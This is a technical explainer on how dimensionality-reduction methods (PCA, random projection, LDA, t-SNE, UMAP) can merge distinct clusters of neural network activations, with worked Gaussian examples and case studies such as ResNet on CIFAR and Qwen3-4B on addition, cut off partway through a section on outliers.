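# Cluster merging errors in low-dimensional projections of neural network activations, and how to detect them

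## What it means for a projection to merge two clusters

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a long vector of numbers called an activation. To learn how a network organises its inputs, researchers often collect activations for thousands of them, compress the vectors to two or three dimensions, and look for groups in the resulting scatterplot. Compression loses information, which can include the difference between two groups. A merging error occurs when two clusters that are well separated in the original activations overlap in the plot, or get the same label from an algorithm that groups the plotted points. The researcher then sees one group where the network has two, and may base an account of the network on that mistake.

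### Activations as a table

Recorded activations form a table with *n* rows, one for each input, and *d* columns, one for each number the layer produces. Recording a layer of 512 numbers for 50,000 images gives 25.6 million entries. In a language model, a row usually stands for one token (a word or a piece of a word), so a sentence fills many rows. In an image network, a row may stand for one position in the picture.

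Each row is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the full space. Rows with similar numbers are close together in this space. A cluster is, loosely, a set of rows that are closer to one another than to the other rows.

We project a cloud of points in 512 dimensions because nobody can look at it directly. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the common approach of mapping the output of the network's final fully connected layer, which holds the features behind the network's decision, to a plane. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) does much the same with the internal states of large language models.

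Some analyses use the projection only as a picture. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words, plots projections of those vectors but computes every measurement on the original vectors. Other analyses use the projected coordinates in further calculations. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) at one point clusters two-dimensional coordinates and trains a second model on the resulting labels. If a projection merges two clusters, it misleads anyone who reads the plot, and when its coordinates are used in further calculations, the error also carries over into the later results.

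### Five common projections

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most and keeps the first two or three. It does not use labels, so the projection preserves a difference between two groups only to the extent that the difference lies along those directions.

Random projection uses directions chosen at random, regardless of the data. It takes little compute and roughly preserves distances if it keeps enough dimensions, but two or three are seldom enough.

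Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) needs labels, which it uses to choose directions that separate the labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. It can still merge groups that the labels leave out. PCA, random projection and LDA are all linear, meaning each projected coordinate is a weighted sum of the original columns.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is nonlinear. It first builds a neighbour graph, a weighted record of which activations lie near which, and then arranges the points on the plane so that strongly connected points sit together. Its main setting, the perplexity, fixes roughly how many neighbours each point has, and typical values run from 5 to 50.

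UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also builds a neighbour graph and then places the points, but it computes the weights and the placement differently. Its counterpart to perplexity is the number of neighbours. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, call building the graph the relationship phase and placing the points the mapping phase, which helps when working out which phase lost a cluster.

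### Classifiers

A projection gives each point a position but does not sort the points into groups. In this report, a classifier is any rule that gives each projected point a group label. The word usually means a rule learned from labelled examples, such as a linear classifier that draws a straight boundary between deer and trucks, but here it also includes clustering algorithms, which receive no labels and form groups from the positions alone. For instance, k-means divides the data into as many groups as the user asks for, while HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. Trained classifiers and clustering algorithms can both give two groups the same label, for different reasons but with the same harm to the interpretation.

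### Neighbours and groups

Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) point out in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* that maps of the Earth have the same faults as maps of activations. An orthogonal projection, which shows the globe as if it were transparent, puts Washington next to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar. The two cities are false neighbours, near each other on the map but not on the globe. The Mercator map keeps them apart, but it has to cut the globe open somewhere, which makes Alaska and Russia missing neighbours, far apart on the map even though they are close on the globe.

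For activations, the definition depends on a number, *k*. Each point has two lists of neighbours, its *k* nearest points in the full space and its *k* nearest points in the projection. A false neighbour appears only on the projection's list, and a missing neighbour appears only on the full-space list. Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2021) write this as the difference between two sets in *Measuring and Explaining the Inter-Cluster Reliability of Multidimensional Projections*.

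Suppose three activations have the coordinates A = (0, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 10) and C = (2, 0, 0), and the projection drops the third coordinate. A and B then land on the same point. Before the projection, A's nearest neighbour was C, at a distance of 2. Afterwards it is B, at a distance of 0. With *k* = 1, B is therefore a false neighbour of A, and C is a missing one. For any fixed *k*, each point has as many false neighbours as missing ones, because each false neighbour takes the place of a true one.

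The count is different if "neighbour" means any point within a fixed radius. C still lies within 2 units of A after the projection, so A has gained a false neighbour without losing a true one. Orthogonal linear projections, including PCA, can shrink distances but never stretch them. *ISilDR* (Cutura, Sadler and colleagues, 2026) states that, under this definition, such projections generate only false neighbours.

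A merging error occurs when two groups that are distinct according to a stated reference receive one label or occupy one region of the projection. A splitting error is the opposite, where one group appears as several or receives several labels. Jeon and colleagues call these errors False Groups and Missing Groups, respectively, when they arise between the full space and the projection.

False neighbours do not always mean that two clusters have merged. A dense cluster can be full of false neighbours that all come from that same cluster, and a few stray points at the border between two groups are not a merge either. Heulot and colleagues also distinguish mild stretching and compression, which makes distances inaccurate but changes no neighbourhoods and leaves clusters whole and separate.

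Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) note in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* that a flat plot must distort any data that don't already lie on a two-dimensional surface. But this distortion doesn't have to merge clusters. A plane has room for two separate clusters, and whether a given pair stays separate depends on the data, the method and the settings.

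### Four stages at which a distinction can vanish

Suppose a researcher expects two groups and the finished figure shows one. The distinction may have vanished at any of four stages:

1. The network never encoded it at that layer. The activations of the two groups are already intermixed in the full space.
2. The projection lost it. The groups are separate in the full space and overlap after the projection.
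3. The classifier lost it. The groups occupy different regions of the projection, but the classifier gives them one label.
4. The display hid it. The coordinates and labels keep the groups apart, but the drawing does not, for example because thousands of dots cover one another.

A merge is an error of the analysis only if the distinction was lost in the projection, the classifier or the display. If the network never encoded the distinction at the layer being studied, a single cluster is the correct picture and may well be the finding. Other layers may still encode the distinction, since a network can discard it after an earlier layer or compute it only in a later one.

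Researchers tend to study these faults separately. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on unreliable analyses with projections, leaves out work on overplotted scatterplots and faulty clustering because neither problem is specific to projections. That boundary is sensible for a survey, but a plot can contain any of the three errors, and a better projection method deals with only one of them.

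The order of the stages helps with diagnosis, because a later stage cannot restore what an earlier one has dropped. Van der Hoorn and colleagues apply this logic within the projection. If the neighbour graph of t-SNE or UMAP does not contain the expected groups, no placement of the points will recover them, and the problem could be in the settings used to build the graph or in the activations themselves. If the graph contains the groups but the plot does not show them, the problem is in the placement.

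Readers often cannot tell from the final plot alone which stage merged two clusters. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 20 broad categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset, each containing five narrower classes. In a t-SNE plot of the category "non-insect invertebrates", crabs and lobsters were mixed together, while the other three classes were further apart. In another category, bicycles were mixed with motorcycles. The researchers conclude that the network does not distinguish all the narrower classes.

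They are probably right. People also find the mixed pairs similar, and when the researchers put unrelated classes into the same category, the classes separated much better, so the method could show a separation where one existed. Still, a lossy projection would also produce a t-SNE plot with two classes mixed together, and only a test in the full space can distinguish the two explanations. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting activations class by class, contains an opposite case, in which groups overlapped on the plane but outlines from a clustering algorithm indicated that they were separable in higher dimensions. Such an algorithm will divide almost any data, so the outlines are evidence of separate groups only where they match the class labels, which the tool lets users check.

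### Distinct by which reference?

A merge exists only relative to a reference, the standard by which two groups count as distinct in the first place. Three are in use:

- **Known labels.** Groups are distinct if someone has labelled them differently, as deer and truck, say, or as English and French.
- **Separation in the full space.** Groups are distinct if their activations form separate clusters before any projection.
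- **Effects on the model's output.** Groups are distinct if the rest of the network treats them differently, so that swapping the activations of one group for those of the other would change what the model does.

Labels are the easiest to apply, but a score based on them measures agreement with only that one classification. *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (2013) acknowledges this limitation but still recommends using labels wherever they exist. Labels may also fit the data badly. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) examines a dataset in which the class "abnormal" falls into several dense regions, so a plot that shows these regions as separate has not split a real cluster. Heulot and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by using only datasets in which every label matched one cluster and no two clusters overlapped, but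 there is no guarantee that newly recorded network activations meet these conditions.

Whether two clusters are separate in the full space depends on the choice of distance and the definition of a cluster. Jeon and colleagues leave both as adjustable settings because they vary with the goal of the analysis. *ERICA* (2026), a paper on the replicability of cluster analysis, says that a dataset usually has more than one credible number of groups. Effects on the output are closest to what most people want to know about a model, but a scatterplot contains no information about them, and measuring them requires running the network again with altered activations.

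The references can give different results. Suppose an ordinary feedforward network gives crabs and lobsters identical activations at some layer. There are two groups according to the labels, so a plot with one blob has merged them. But there is only one group in the full space. There is also only one group when judged by the effect on the output, because the later layers receive the same vector in both cases and so produce the same output. The blob is not a projection error, because the network had already merged the two groups before the activations were projected.

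Yang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and joined the classes in pairs, such as deer with truck. They trained ResNet-18 on the five resulting labels until it made no errors on the training images. A PCA plot of the last hidden layer's activations showed five clusters. In the full space, however, images of the same original class lay closer together than images of the two classes that shared a label, and t-SNE plots of one pair at a time showed two clusters.

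The researchers then reconstructed ten labels by clustering, without looking at the originals, and trained a linear classifier on the full activations with these labels. It reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test images, under the best matching of clusters to classes. So the PCA plot shows deer and trucks as one cluster, and whether that is a merging error depends on the reference:

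| Reference | Deer and trucks count as | The single PCA cluster is |
|---|---|---|
| The five training labels | one group | correct |
| The ten original labels | two groups | a merge |
| Separation in the full space | two groups | a merge |
| The label that the network predicts for the training images | one group | correct |

The researchers found this hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, so we can't assume that any given network has it. They also did not test whether the remaining difference between deer and trucks affects the output without changing the predicted label, for example by shifting the network's confidence. If it does, deer and trucks count as two groups under a reference that uses the whole output, even though they share a predicted label.

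## How PCA and other linear projections make clusters overlap

In the PCA plot by Yang and colleagues, deer and trucks formed one cluster even though they lay apart in the full space. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, and the difference between deer and trucks presumably accounted for far less variance than the differences among the five training labels. Any linear projection can merge clusters in this way, and for clusters of a simple shape we can calculate how much of their separation it loses.

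### Measuring separation

Take two clusters of equal size, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their means differ by a vector *m*. Both have the same covariance matrix *S*, a table of how much the activations within a cluster vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. The separation *D* between the clusters is then given by

*D*² = *m*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*m*

With a single axis, *D* is the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation within a cluster. With several uncorrelated axes, *D*² is the sum of the squares of this ratio on each axis.

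The lowest error rate any classifier can reach on new points is Φ(−*D*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives this standard formula and the rule that achieves it, which projects every point onto the direction *S*⁻¹*m* and cuts halfway between the two means. The cut is *D*/2 standard deviations from each mean, so the rule misclassifies a point only when it lies further than that from its own mean, towards the other cluster. The error rate is 0.13% for *D* = 6, 16% for *D* = 2, and 50% (chance level) for *D* = 0.

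No linear projection can raise *D*. Any classifier for the projected points can also classify the full activations by projecting them first, so a projection can't lower the best possible error.

Geometry tells us how much a given projection loses. If the columns of a matrix *P* hold the directions we keep, the separation afterwards is

*D*ₚ² = (*P*ᵀ*m*)ᵀ(*P*ᵀ*SP*)⁻¹(*P*ᵀ*m*)

If we rescale the full space so that each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the means lie *D* apart. *D*ₚ is the length of the line between them after orthogonal projection onto the directions we keep, so it can't exceed *D*. The two are equal only if *S*⁻¹*m* is a linear combination of the directions we keep.

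The formula assumes that the two clusters have the same shape. If one cluster is tight and the other is wide but both have the same mean, *D* = 0, even though a curved boundary could separate many of the points. Real activations are also rarely Gaussian, so *D* is a guide to how projections behave and not an exact forecast for a particular network.

### Keeping 98% of the variance and losing both clusters

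Suppose the activations form two clusters and have three uncorrelated axes. The standard deviations within each cluster are 10, 5 and 0.5, and the cluster means are 3 apart on the third axis and equal on the other two. The means are therefore 3/0.5 = 6 standard deviations apart, so the best classifier in the full space misclassifies 0.13% of points.

PCA ranks the axes by total variance, which is 10² = 100 on the first axis and 5² = 25 on the second. On the third, the spread within the clusters contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and the gap between the means contributes 3²/4 = 2.25, for a total of 2.5. The first two principal components are therefore the first two axes, which hold 98% of the variance (125 of 127.5). The clusters coincide on both, so *D* falls from 6 to 0 and the error rises from 0.13% to 50%.

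This plot would show one featureless cloud, yet a researcher who read "98% of variance explained" under it would have good reason to trust it. The third axis would replace the second only if its variance exceeded 25, which would require the cluster means to be about 10 apart, or 20 standard deviations. The clusters would already be distinct at much smaller separations.

Small clusters are even more likely to be hidden by PCA. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the covariance of a mixture of two groups. The contribution from the gap between their means is proportional to the product of the groups' shares of the data. This product is 0.25 for two equal groups, but only 0.0099 if one group makes up 1% of the data. In that case, the means in our example would have to be 50 apart before the third axis ranked among the top two. A behaviour that appears in one row in a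 hundred can therefore form a fully separate cluster in the activations without being visible as one in a PCA plot.

Analysts often divide each column by its standard deviation before running PCA, so that no column dominates just because of its scale. This doesn't help in this example because the three axes are uncorrelated, so once each has a variance of 1, PCA's choice among them is arbitrary.

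Statisticians have known for decades that PCA can hide clusters. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) repeats an example that Chang published in 1983, a simulated mixture in 15 dimensions. A plot of the first two principal components shows no sign of clusters, and the analyst needs the first and last components to see them. In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, Brubaker and Vempala (2008) describe the general case as two parallel pancakes, which are clusters that are wide in every direction except one and are separated along that direction.

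Brubaker and Vempala also found a way to recover the thin direction without labels. They rescale the data until the variance is the same in every direction, so ordinary PCA can no longer rank directions by variance. They then give more weight to points near the centre and recompute the mean and covariance. Either the weighted mean shifts along the line between the clusters, or the top principal component of the weighted data points along that line. They prove that this works for any two Gaussian clusters that a flat boundary separates well enough, given a number of samples that grows polynomially with the dimension. With thousands of dimensions, that could be far more activations than anyone records, so the result mainly shows that unlabelled data contain enough information to find the direction.

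### Round clusters and random directions

PCA does much better when the clusters are round. Brubaker and Vempala cite a proof by Vempala and Wang that, for a mixture of *k* spherical Gaussians, the space spanned by the top *k* principal components contains every cluster's mean. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* gives a related condition for two groups of any shape. The first component lines up with the difference between the means when the largest variance within the groups is small compared with the squared distance between them. Checking this condition requires already knowing the groups that the plot is meant to reveal.

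Random projection has the opposite strengths. Take two round clusters in 512 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so that *S* is the identity matrix, and put their means 6 apart. *D* is again 6. Now project onto two directions chosen at random. The spread within each cluster is still 1 in the plane, but the difference between the means is one fixed vector in a space of 512 dimensions, and two random directions capture on average only 2/512 of its squared length. The separation shrinks to about

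6 × √(2/512) = 0.375

and the best possible error rises to about 43%. Drawing another pair of directions will hardly help. Fewer than one draw in a thousand leaves *D* above 1, where the error is still 31%.

Given enough activations, PCA's first component would lie along the line between the means of the same clusters, because the variance is 1 + 6²/4 = 10 along that line and 1 in each of the other 511 directions. The first two components would hold only about 2% of the total variance but all of the separation between the clusters.

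| Clusters | Directions kept | Variance kept | *D* afterwards | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three axes, elongated | First two principal components | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| Three axes, elongated | Third axis alone | 2% | 6 | 0.13% |
| 512 dimensions, round | Two random directions | 0.4% | about 0.375 | about 43% |
| 512 dimensions, round | First two principal components | 2% | 6 | 0.13% |

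The share of variance that a projection keeps therefore tells us nothing about whether it keeps two given clusters apart.

Random projection has a better reputation than the third row suggests because its users usually keep more than two dimensions. According to *High-dimensional clustering via Random Projections* (2019), Dasgupta proved in 2000 that a random projection can preserve a mixture of *G* Gaussian clusters almost perfectly in a number of dimensions proportional to log *G*, regardless of the data's original dimension, and that the result gets worse only gradually below that number.

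This is consistent with the calculation above because the guarantee is for clusters whose means are far apart relative to the clusters' radius. A round cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in 512 dimensions has a radius of about √512, or 22.6, so means 6 apart are close by that measure. If the means were 22.6 apart, projecting onto two random dimensions would give an error of about 24%, and projecting onto ten would give about 6%.

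*Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) compares random projection with PCA by using each to reduce the same clustered data to ten dimensions. Random projection preserves the separation between the clusters, whereas PCA "virtually collapses all the clusters into one". The paper recommends random projection for its predictability, since its performance does not depend on the dataset.

### Features that PCA hides in trained networks

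The examples so far use invented numbers, so they don't show how trained networks spread their activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) examined this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. After training, the networks answered both questions perfectly on new inputs.

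A plot of the first two principal components of the last hidden layer showed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. Each cluster mixed inputs with different answers to the hard question. The researchers then kept only the top few components and tested how well the model could still answer. With two components, it answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. When the researchers removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy question fell first.

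In a network with one easy question, the hard feature appeared along the third component, and each additional easy question moved it one component later. A plot of only the first two components would have missed it in all of these networks.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network used the missing distinction by adding a vector to the activations that pointed from one answer to the other. They could flip the answer to the hard question for every input, and the answer to the easy one changed only when the vector was extremely large. The PCA plot therefore contained a merging error by all three references in the previous section. Flipping the hard answer also took a smaller vector than flipping the easy one, because the hard feature's groups lay closer together along its direction.

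Simplicity only partly explains how much variance a feature takes up. Features that the network learned earlier, or that appeared more often in the training data, also took up more variance, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. With some common training algorithms and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the bias toward simple features reversed by the end of training. Some image networks also represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn, so the top components don't always show the simplest feature. All of these networks were trained on artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues extrapolate that PCA would probably hide more in a realistic model with hundreds of features.

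*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) revisits these results and discusses what they mean for neuroscientists, who use many of the same methods on brains. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only around 5%. A regression that predicts activations from features would therefore rank the easy feature far higher, even though the network relied on each feature for one of its two outputs.

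The paper finds a similar bias in representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both. A network trained on both questions looked very much like one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. Representational similarity analysis also treats variance as a measure of importance, so using it instead of PCA does not remove the problem. Researchers who simplify a transformer's attention vectors with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, run a similar risk.

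In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 sums of three long integers to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters. They recorded its 2,560 final-layer activations as it wrote the fifth digit of each answer. The correct digit depends on the carry from the columns to the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2. In a UMAP plot, the activations formed ten regions, one for each digit, and each region contained three strands, one for each carry. A t-SNE plot looked much the same.

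The PCA plot showed only the digits, and the strands merged. The first two components explained about 18% of the variance (9.76% and 8.22%). Wen and colleagues attribute the merging to this low share and to the nonlinear shape of the data.

Their own results cast some doubt on that explanation. A logistic classifier trained on the full activations identified the carry with 96.84% accuracy, and such a classifier is linear. It computes a weighted sum for each of the three carries and picks the largest. Which sum is largest depends only on the differences between them, and these involve just two directions in the full space. So there is a two-dimensional linear projection in which straight boundaries separate the three carries with the same accuracy. The data may well be curved, but a linear projection could have shown the carry, and PCA produced a different one. The low share of variance isn't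 conclusive evidence for the explanation either, as the 512-dimensional example shows.

### Choosing directions with labels

If we already know which groups we want to keep apart, we can use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to choose the directions. For two groups, it finds the direction *w* that maximises the squared gap between the projected means divided by the variance within the groups:

*J*(*w*) = (*w*ᵀ*m*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Sw*)

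The solution is *w* = *S*⁻¹*m*, the same direction the best classifier uses, and the maximum is *D*². A single LDA direction therefore preserves the full separation between two Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance. In the three-axis example, this direction is the third axis, which PCA discarded.

Projecting onto the line between the two means, without using the covariance matrix, can lose most of the separation. Suppose two axes are uncorrelated within each cluster, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and the means differ by 10 on the first axis and 3 on the second. The full separation is √(1² + 6²) = 6.1 standard deviations. The line between the means runs mostly along the noisy first axis, so projecting onto it reduces the separation to 1.1, and the best possible error is 29%. LDA puts nearly all its weight on the second axis and has an error of about 0.1%.

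LDA finds at most one direction fewer than the number of groups, so separating ten classes can take nine directions, but a plot shows only two. It ranks the directions by how well they separate the groups overall, so a few distant groups can determine both axes while others overlap. If we fitted LDA to Yang and colleagues' five training labels, it would treat the difference between deer and trucks as variation within a single group.

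LDA can also produce the opposite error, showing separate clusters where none exist. Suppose we record 1,000 activations of 2,560 numbers each and assign them to two groups by tossing a coin. Finding a direction that sends every member of the first group to +1 and every member of the second to −1 means solving 1,000 equations with 2,560 unknowns. A solution exists if the activations are linearly independent. Projected onto this direction, each random group lands on a single point, but new activations could fall anywhere along it.

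LDA is optimal only if we know *S* and *m*, and in practice we have to estimate both. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) attributes LDA's failure in high dimensions to poor estimates of the two, and *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) proves that the standard method fails when there are more dimensions than samples. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the classical theory already breaks down when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of samples. Network layers often have thousands of dimensions, so an LDA plot means little without a test on activations that weren't used to choose the direction.

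*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used LDA to look for relations between words in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. If the model represents "capital of" as a direction, the vector from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the vector from Switzerland to Bern, and the four words should form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. The researchers computed the difference vector for each pair of words and clustered these vectors with k-means, expecting one cluster for each relation, but at first they found mostly noise.

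Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to word length. In the model's earliest layer, the first principal component of the differences mainly reflected how much the words differed in length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three. They call such directions distractors, because they carry a lot of variance but have nothing to do with meaning. Some distractors were harder to interpret than word length.

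The researchers then used LDA to remove the distractors. LDA uses labels to distinguish them from real differences, treating variation between relations as signal and variation within a relation as noise. The clusters became much tighter and the expected shapes appeared. Dropping the top principal components is a simpler way to remove high-variance directions, and it would work in the three-axis example, but for the round clusters in 512 dimensions it would delete the only direction that separates them.

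The evidence that word length is a distractor is good, because Li and colleagues plotted the first component against the difference in length and found a clear linear relationship. The tighter clusters are weaker evidence, because LDA chooses its directions to tighten the labelled groups, so some improvement was guaranteed. The researchers also don't describe testing the projection on word pairs left out of the fit.

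## How t-SNE and UMAP place separate clusters together

In the Qwen3-4B experiment, t-SNE and UMAP both separated the three carries that PCA merged. Both methods work from a neighbour graph instead of ranking directions by variance, so a low-variance distinction can survive if it affects which activations are neighbours. Clusters can still merge, either because the graph links them or because the method places them together even though the graph doesn't link them.

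### t-SNE step by step

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. If activations *i* and *j* are a distance *d*ᵢⱼ apart in the full space, it computes

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2*σ*ᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every activation *k* except *i*. This is the probability of picking *j* as a neighbour of *i* if the chance falls with distance along a Gaussian curve of width *σ*ᵢ. The probabilities for each *i* add up to 1. t-SNE then combines the two directions into one weight per pair, *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*))/2*n*, and these weights make up the neighbour graph.

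The user chooses one perplexity for the whole dataset, and t-SNE adjusts each width *σ*ᵢ until every activation has that perplexity. The perplexity of activation *i* is 2 to the power of *H*, where *H* is the entropy (in bits) of the probabilities for *i*. It measures how many neighbours *i* effectively has. If the probability is divided equally among 30 other activations, for example, the perplexity is 30. Because every activation has the same perplexity, the widths are narrower in dense regions and wider in sparse ones.

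The second step defines similarities on the plane. If the points for *i* and *j* are a distance *e*ᵢⱼ apart there, their similarity *q*ᵢⱼ is 1/(1 + *e*ᵢⱼ²), divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs. The function 1/(1 + *e*²) has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at large distances. It reaches 0.01 at a distance of about 10, whereas the Gaussian exp(−*e*²) reaches 0.01 at 2.1. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore sit far apart, which matters because a plane has much less room than the full space.

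In the third step, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of weights:

KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ)

This measure penalises missing neighbours more than false ones. A missing neighbour with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the sum. Swapping the two values gives a false neighbour, whose term is about −0.0005. False neighbours still increase the sum indirectly, because all the *q* values must add up to 1 and a high *q* for one pair leaves less for the others.

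t-SNE lowers the divergence by gradient descent, a long series of small moves. Each move combines an attraction between points with a large *p*ᵢⱼ and a repulsion between all points that are close on the plane. Most implementations begin with a phase called early exaggeration, which multiplies every *p*ᵢⱼ by a constant so that attraction dominates and clusters contract. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, report that a widely used implementation multiplies by 12 for the first 250 moves.

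### How UMAP differs

UMAP's neighbour graph links each activation to its *k* nearest neighbours, so two activations have a nonzero weight between them only if at least one is among the other's *k* nearest. The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and the weights of the others decrease with distance, at a rate set so that each activation's *k* weights add up to log₂ *k*. If the two directions of a link have weights *a* and *b*, the combined weight is *a* + *b* − *ab*.

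To place the points, UMAP repeatedly samples a link, choosing strong links more often, and pulls its two ends together. After each pull, it picks a few points at random and pushes one end of the link away from them. This avoids computing the repulsion between every pair, but *On UMAP's True Loss Function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that it also makes the repulsion far weaker than UMAP's published objective implies. In a dataset of 86,024 worm cells, the average repulsive weight should have been 0.9999 under that objective, but the largest effective weight was 0.0043.

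With so little repulsion, the strength of a link hardly affects the layout. For a pair of points with link weight *w* and repulsive weight *r*, the effective objective is lowest when their similarity on the plane is *w*/(*w* + *r*). With *r* = 0.0043, this target is 0.996 for a link of weight 1 and still 0.96 for a link of weight 0.1. When Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the link weights in the worm data, the plot looked much the same. UMAP therefore mostly reproduces which points are linked, and a weak link between two clusters has nearly the same target as a strong link within one.

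The weak repulsion also makes groups contract. Damrich and Hamprecht gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, which needed no reduction in dimension, and started it from the correct positions. UMAP shrank the ring's width almost to a line. When the ring was one of twenty in a larger dataset, its width disappeared. A distinction across the width of a narrow group could disappear in the same way, even though the group as a whole would look crisp and well separated.

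### Merges that start in the neighbour graph

If the perplexity is larger than a cluster, t-SNE has to link the cluster's points to points outside it. In a simple example, two clusters have 20 activations each, and the rest of the dataset is much further away. All distances within the clusters are equal, and so are all distances between them. At a perplexity of 19, t-SNE can assign all of an activation's neighbor probability to the other 19 in its cluster. At 30, a common default, it has to assign about 17% to the other cluster. At 38, it has to assign 40%, and a link within a cluster is only 1.6 times as strong as one between clusters.

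Moving the two clusters further apart doesn't change these shares as long as the rest of the data stays much more distant, because t-SNE widens *σ*ᵢ until it reaches the chosen perplexity. UMAP has the same problem. With 30 neighbours, each activation in a cluster of 20 must have at least 11 links to activations outside the cluster.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, conclude that the sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size. This is hard to apply when cluster sizes are unknown or very different. Subsampling to save time can also leave a cluster with too few points for the chosen perplexity. A behaviour that makes up 1% of 50,000 activations has 500 points, more than enough for a perplexity of 30, but a random sample of 1,000 activations would contain only about ten of them.

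If the perplexity is at least *n* − 1, t-SNE gives every pair of points the same weight, regardless of the distances in the data, so the graph contains no groups. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that the arrangement with the lowest divergence then puts every point in the same place. The same happens if all the activations are equally far apart.

Bridging points are another cause. An activation that lies between two clusters can be a close neighbour of both, and enough such links can pull the clusters together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) found in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one well-placed point could be enough. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two groups until they added a single "poison point" at the mean of the data. PCA still showed both clusters, with the extra point between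 them. The effect on t-SNE persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

High-dimensional geometry gives a single point this much influence. Suppose the clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions and their means are fairly close together. Two points from the same cluster are about √4,000, or 63, apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the mean. The poison point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. At a perplexity of 30, about half of each point's probability would go to it. With so much probability on one neighbour, t-SNE has to increase *σ*ᵢ to reach the required perplexity, which widens the curve and makes the probabilities differ less between the two clusters.

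Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can completely lose the difference between clustered and unclustered data at a perplexity of 1, where all of each point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. They construct one dataset with two clear clusters and another in which all points are equally far apart. Adding a suitable point to each gives both datasets the same set of possible t-SNE results. Nobody would choose a perplexity of 1 for a real plot, so the experiments at ordinary settings are more relevant here than the theorem.

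The researchers also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They scored the plots with the silhouette score. For each point, this is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is the point's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers then added 220 poison points, about 10% of the data, which they built by averaging articles from different parts of the data to contradict the topics. Adding these points could halve the average score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot.

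UMAP was less sensitive to a single poison point, although several could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably. One possible defence is to use a "mutual" graph, which links two activations only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. *Clustering with UMAP* (2021) finds that this graph usually separates similar classes better than UMAP's default, because it drops loose links and reduces the influence of points that are neighbours of very many others. However, it also left about 7,000 points (10%) of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in small components with no link to the rest, which then had to be reconnected.

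### Outliers absorbed into the bulk

t-SNE gives every activation neighbours, however distant they are. An outlier's outgoing probabilities add up to 1, so its links to the rest of the data have a total weight of at least 1/(2*n*) at any distance, where *n* is the number of points. These links pull the outlier towards the other points.

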